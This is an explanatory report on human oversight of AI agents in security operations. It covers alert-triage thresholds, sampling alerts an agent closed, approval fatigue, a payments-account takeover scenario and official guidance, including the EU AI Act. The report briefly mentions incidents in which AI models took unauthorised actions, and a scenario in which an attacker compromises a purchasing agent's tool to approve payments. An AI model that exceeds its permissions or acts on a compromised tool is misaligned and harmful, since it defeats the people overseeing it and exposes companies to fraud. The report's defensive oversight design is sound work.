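*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes correcting the software's estimated probability of an attack for overconfidence and showing it with a recommendation that weighs the harm of missed attacks against that of needless escalations. If missing an attack is ten times as bad as escalating a harmless alert, an alert should be escalated when the probability of an attack is above about 9%. In a simulation, following this recommendation did far better than escalating only above 70%. But no analysts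 took part, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that they would otherwise use the 70% rule. The proposed safeguard of escalating every alert between 45% and 55% has no effect when the threshold is 9%, because those alerts are already escalated.

Somebody also needs the authority to decide. An analyst at 3 a.m. may recognise an attack on the payment server but be afraid to stop every customer's payments. A company can settle this in advance by naming a decision-maker and a deputy for each important system, and by stating what the analyst may do if neither answers. It should also name who can reconnect an isolated machine, because a user whose machine was isolated by mistake may otherwise have to wait for someone who is on holiday.

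The hardest design decision is what the software should do if nobody responds. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that an uncertain agent stop and escalate to a person by default. That is sensible when the main danger is the agent's own action, but an intruder keeps working while the agent waits. The default should therefore depend on the action. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the software might isolate a laptop but leave the payment server running and call the next person on the list.

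### Making a cancellation reach everyone

The cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School still brought police because the principal had the picture on her phone and overlooked the separate text message cancelling it.

A better system would keep one live record for each case and send people a link to it instead of a copy of the picture. Anyone who opened the link after the cancellation would see "cancelled" across the image. The system would also list everyone who had received or forwarded the alert and ask them to confirm that they had seen the cancellation. A person would phone those who did not reply, starting with anyone already acting on the alert. A police dispatcher who had received the alert would need the same updates and a way to recall officers.

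Computers can also check whether a case is still open. A firewall could block an address for 30 minutes at a time and renew the block only while the case remains open. If the message cancelling a block is lost, the address then stays blocked for at most 30 minutes longer than necessary. However, an attacker who disables the case system may also end the blocks, so that system needs strong protection.

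### Finding attacks that the software dismissed

When software wrongly closes an alert about a real attack, nobody complains, so a SOC has to look for these errors. It can start by requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, as AIDA does. An agent should have to find positive evidence of an innocent cause, such as a scheduled backup, before it closes an alert.

When a search returns no records, the agent could look for any activity from the same computer in the same hour before treating the empty result as evidence. If that search also returns nothing, the logs may be missing or the agent may be looking in the wrong place, and the alert goes to a person. Stricter rules will send analysts more harmless alerts, so they work only if the team has time to read them.

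Analysts can also review a random sample of the alerts the agent closed. They should not see the agent's verdict first, because a wrong "harmless" verdict made analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial much more likely to miss a threat. Mixing the sample with new alerts would hide which ones the agent had closed.

Checking a random sample of closed alerts finds frequent errors quickly. The simplest agent in Tsegai and colleagues' main test closed 1,112 alerts, and 8% of them came from the attack. A random sample of 30 would have had a more than 90% chance of including at least one alert from the attack.

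Rare errors are much harder to find. Suppose an agent closes 3,000 alerts a day and one in 1,000 of them is a real attack. Reviewing 30 a day takes five hours at ten minutes each, yet a month's sample has about a 40% chance of containing no attacks. If the analysts find none, the agent could still be missing as many as ten attacks a day. A SOC can improve its chances by reviewing more of the riskiest closures, such as those involving administrators, and by staging harmless attacks to see whether the agent closes the alerts they trigger.

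A monthly report could also give error rates for each office or type of connection. Suppose the software blocked 5 of 20,000 legitimate logins in Leeds and 3 of 2,000 in Nairobi. Nairobi's rate is six times as high. Three cases are too few to trust the exact ratio, but they justify checking the rule and perhaps requiring approval before it blocks anyone else. The law may limit checks that need sensitive data, though Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that recent amendments widen the legal basis in the EU for some processing to detect bias.

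### A suspected takeover of a payments account

Suppose the accountant from Leeds can approve supplier payments, which her company sends to the bank at 18:00. At 17:20 someone in Lisbon enters the right password for her account and completes the second login step. At 17:26 a new rule in her mailbox starts hiding messages from a timber supplier. The supplier's bank details change at 17:31, and at 17:33 someone uses her account to approve a payment of £84,000 to the supplier.

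None of these events proves a theft. The accountant is in Lisbon, and suppliers do change banks. But the SIEM links the events, and at 17:34 the software ends her sessions and holds every payment the account has approved since 17:20. Both actions are easy to reverse and affect one person and one supplier, so they need no approval. The hold is in the payment system, where someone who controls her account can't lift it. The software leaves the account enabled because she has to approve wages in the morning.

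A read-only agent then gathers evidence. It finds that the login came from a device she has not used before, while her company laptop was online at her hotel through a different internet provider. It also finds her travel booking and lists a new phone as a possible explanation for the login.

At 17:37 the system alerts the analyst on duty, who has authority over the account, and the finance manager, who has authority over the payment. The message lists what the software has already done and what it will do if nobody answers. Without an answer, the payment stays on hold past 18:00, because paying a supplier a day late costs little. If the unfamiliar device logs in again, the software will disable the account and call the deputy.

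The analyst calls the accountant, using the number in her personnel file because a thief could have changed the one in her account. She says she is in Lisbon but has not changed the supplier's details. The analyst disables the account, removes the mailbox rule and any login methods the thief has added, and searches for the same device elsewhere. The finance manager cancels the payment. By morning the accountant has a clean account and can approve the wages.

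If she had made the changes herself, the finance manager would still have called the supplier, using a phone number from an old contract, to confirm the new bank details. The analyst would then have closed the case, which would have lifted the hold and notified everyone who had received the alert. Because of the mistake, she would have had to log in once more, and a payment would have been delayed by a day.

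The call to the supplier matters even when the accountant's login is genuine. A thief who has broken into the supplier's email can send her new bank details, and she may approve the payment in good faith from her own laptop, so nothing about her account would look suspicious.

The procedure would also have to change if an AI agent approved the payments. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker compromises a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made the request, and there is nobody to telephone. A company would need a person to confirm changes to bank details, or a payment system that prevents the agent from both changing them and approving the payment.

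### When approval becomes a formality

Critics object that a person who receives too many approval requests will stop reading them, and a 2022 attack on Uber supports this. An intruder who had a contractor's password kept trying to log in, each time sending an approval request to the contractor's phone, until the contractor accepted one. A SOC that asks for 200 approvals a day, at five minutes each, probably won't get the nearly 17 hours of careful attention they require.

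The best way to prevent inattentive approvals is to ask analysts for fewer of them. If software can end sessions and briefly isolate laptops by itself, up to a set limit, analysts can concentrate on the few actions that could stop the business. Approval requests can also be designed to require some attention. Microsoft's login app now makes users type a number shown on the login screen, which a person who didn't start the login can't see. Similarly, analysts could be required to select which server will stop and who will lose access.

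Counting approvals won't show whether reviewers are paying attention, because approving 99% of requests is correct if 99% are sound. Planting a few bad requests and checking whether reviewers reject them would be a better test. Airports do something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Planted requests take time and may annoy analysts, and someone must make sure that none are carried out if a reviewer approves them.

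If a company doesn't have enough staff to review decisions properly, it would do better to call the action automatic and limit what it can affect. A token approval adds delay and makes the analyst look responsible for a decision that the software effectively made.

### What official guidance recommends

On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, including the UK's NCSC, released joint guidance that recommends using AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks (CISA, 2026). Taken literally, that would rule out most SOC work, since security logs are sensitive and a missed attack is not a low risk.

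The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* is more favourable to automation. It recommends automated triage and responses that are "pre-approved, narrowly-scoped, and reversible", and advises organisations to practise blocking network traffic and resetting every password quickly. The two positions are compatible if responses follow fixed playbooks and agents only investigate, but they conflict if an agent chooses the response.

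In August the British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies published advice on using AI for defence. NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026) calls human oversight essential but basic security more important. Eight days later, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, Britain's NCSC issued interim advice while it prepared formal guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the interim advice recommends tight access controls, human oversight and sandboxing, which confines an agent to a restricted environment. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that it also recommends an emergency shutdown.

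NIST leaves more of the choice to each organisation. The examples it publishes with its Cybersecurity Framework include both automatic containment and manual containment by responders. In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST asks organisations to define human oversight and have a way to deactivate a system that doesn't behave as intended.

The agencies agree on limited permissions and human oversight. They give little guidance on specific numbers, such as how many accounts a cap should allow or how many closed alerts to sample, and they cite few measurements for choosing these numbers.

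### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override or reverse its output, stop it safely, and remain aware of automation bias.

These rules do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original August deadline. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the law's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The deadlines were delayed partly because the technical standards were late, and only one had appeared by October.

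Most security software will probably fall outside Article 14 even then. An AI system that protects critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it is a "safety component". McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that the Commission's draft guidelines distinguish safety components from cybersecurity components. For example, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* treats cameras that directly protect an electricity site's perimeter as high-risk, but not software that looks for intruders on a grid's computer network. A tool that monitors employees' behaviour could still be high-risk under the separate rules for employment.

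According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use before December 2027 are also exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Article 14 sets its strictest rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a shopper's face in a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. SpringLex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) shows that this category excludes systems that only confirm a person is who they claim to be, such as a phone checking its owner's face. EU or national law can also waive the two-person check for police, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate, and these include some of the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

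A second reviewer helps more when the two reviewers make different mistakes. Analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial accepted 54% of the agent's false alarms. If two reviewers of face matches each made mistakes at that rate, independently of each other, both would accept a false match 29% of the time. But the figure could stay close to 54% if both looked at the same poor photograph after seeing the same high score. The preamble to the law, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system, so a company that wants an independent second opinion should hide the score and the first reviewer's answer from the second reviewer.
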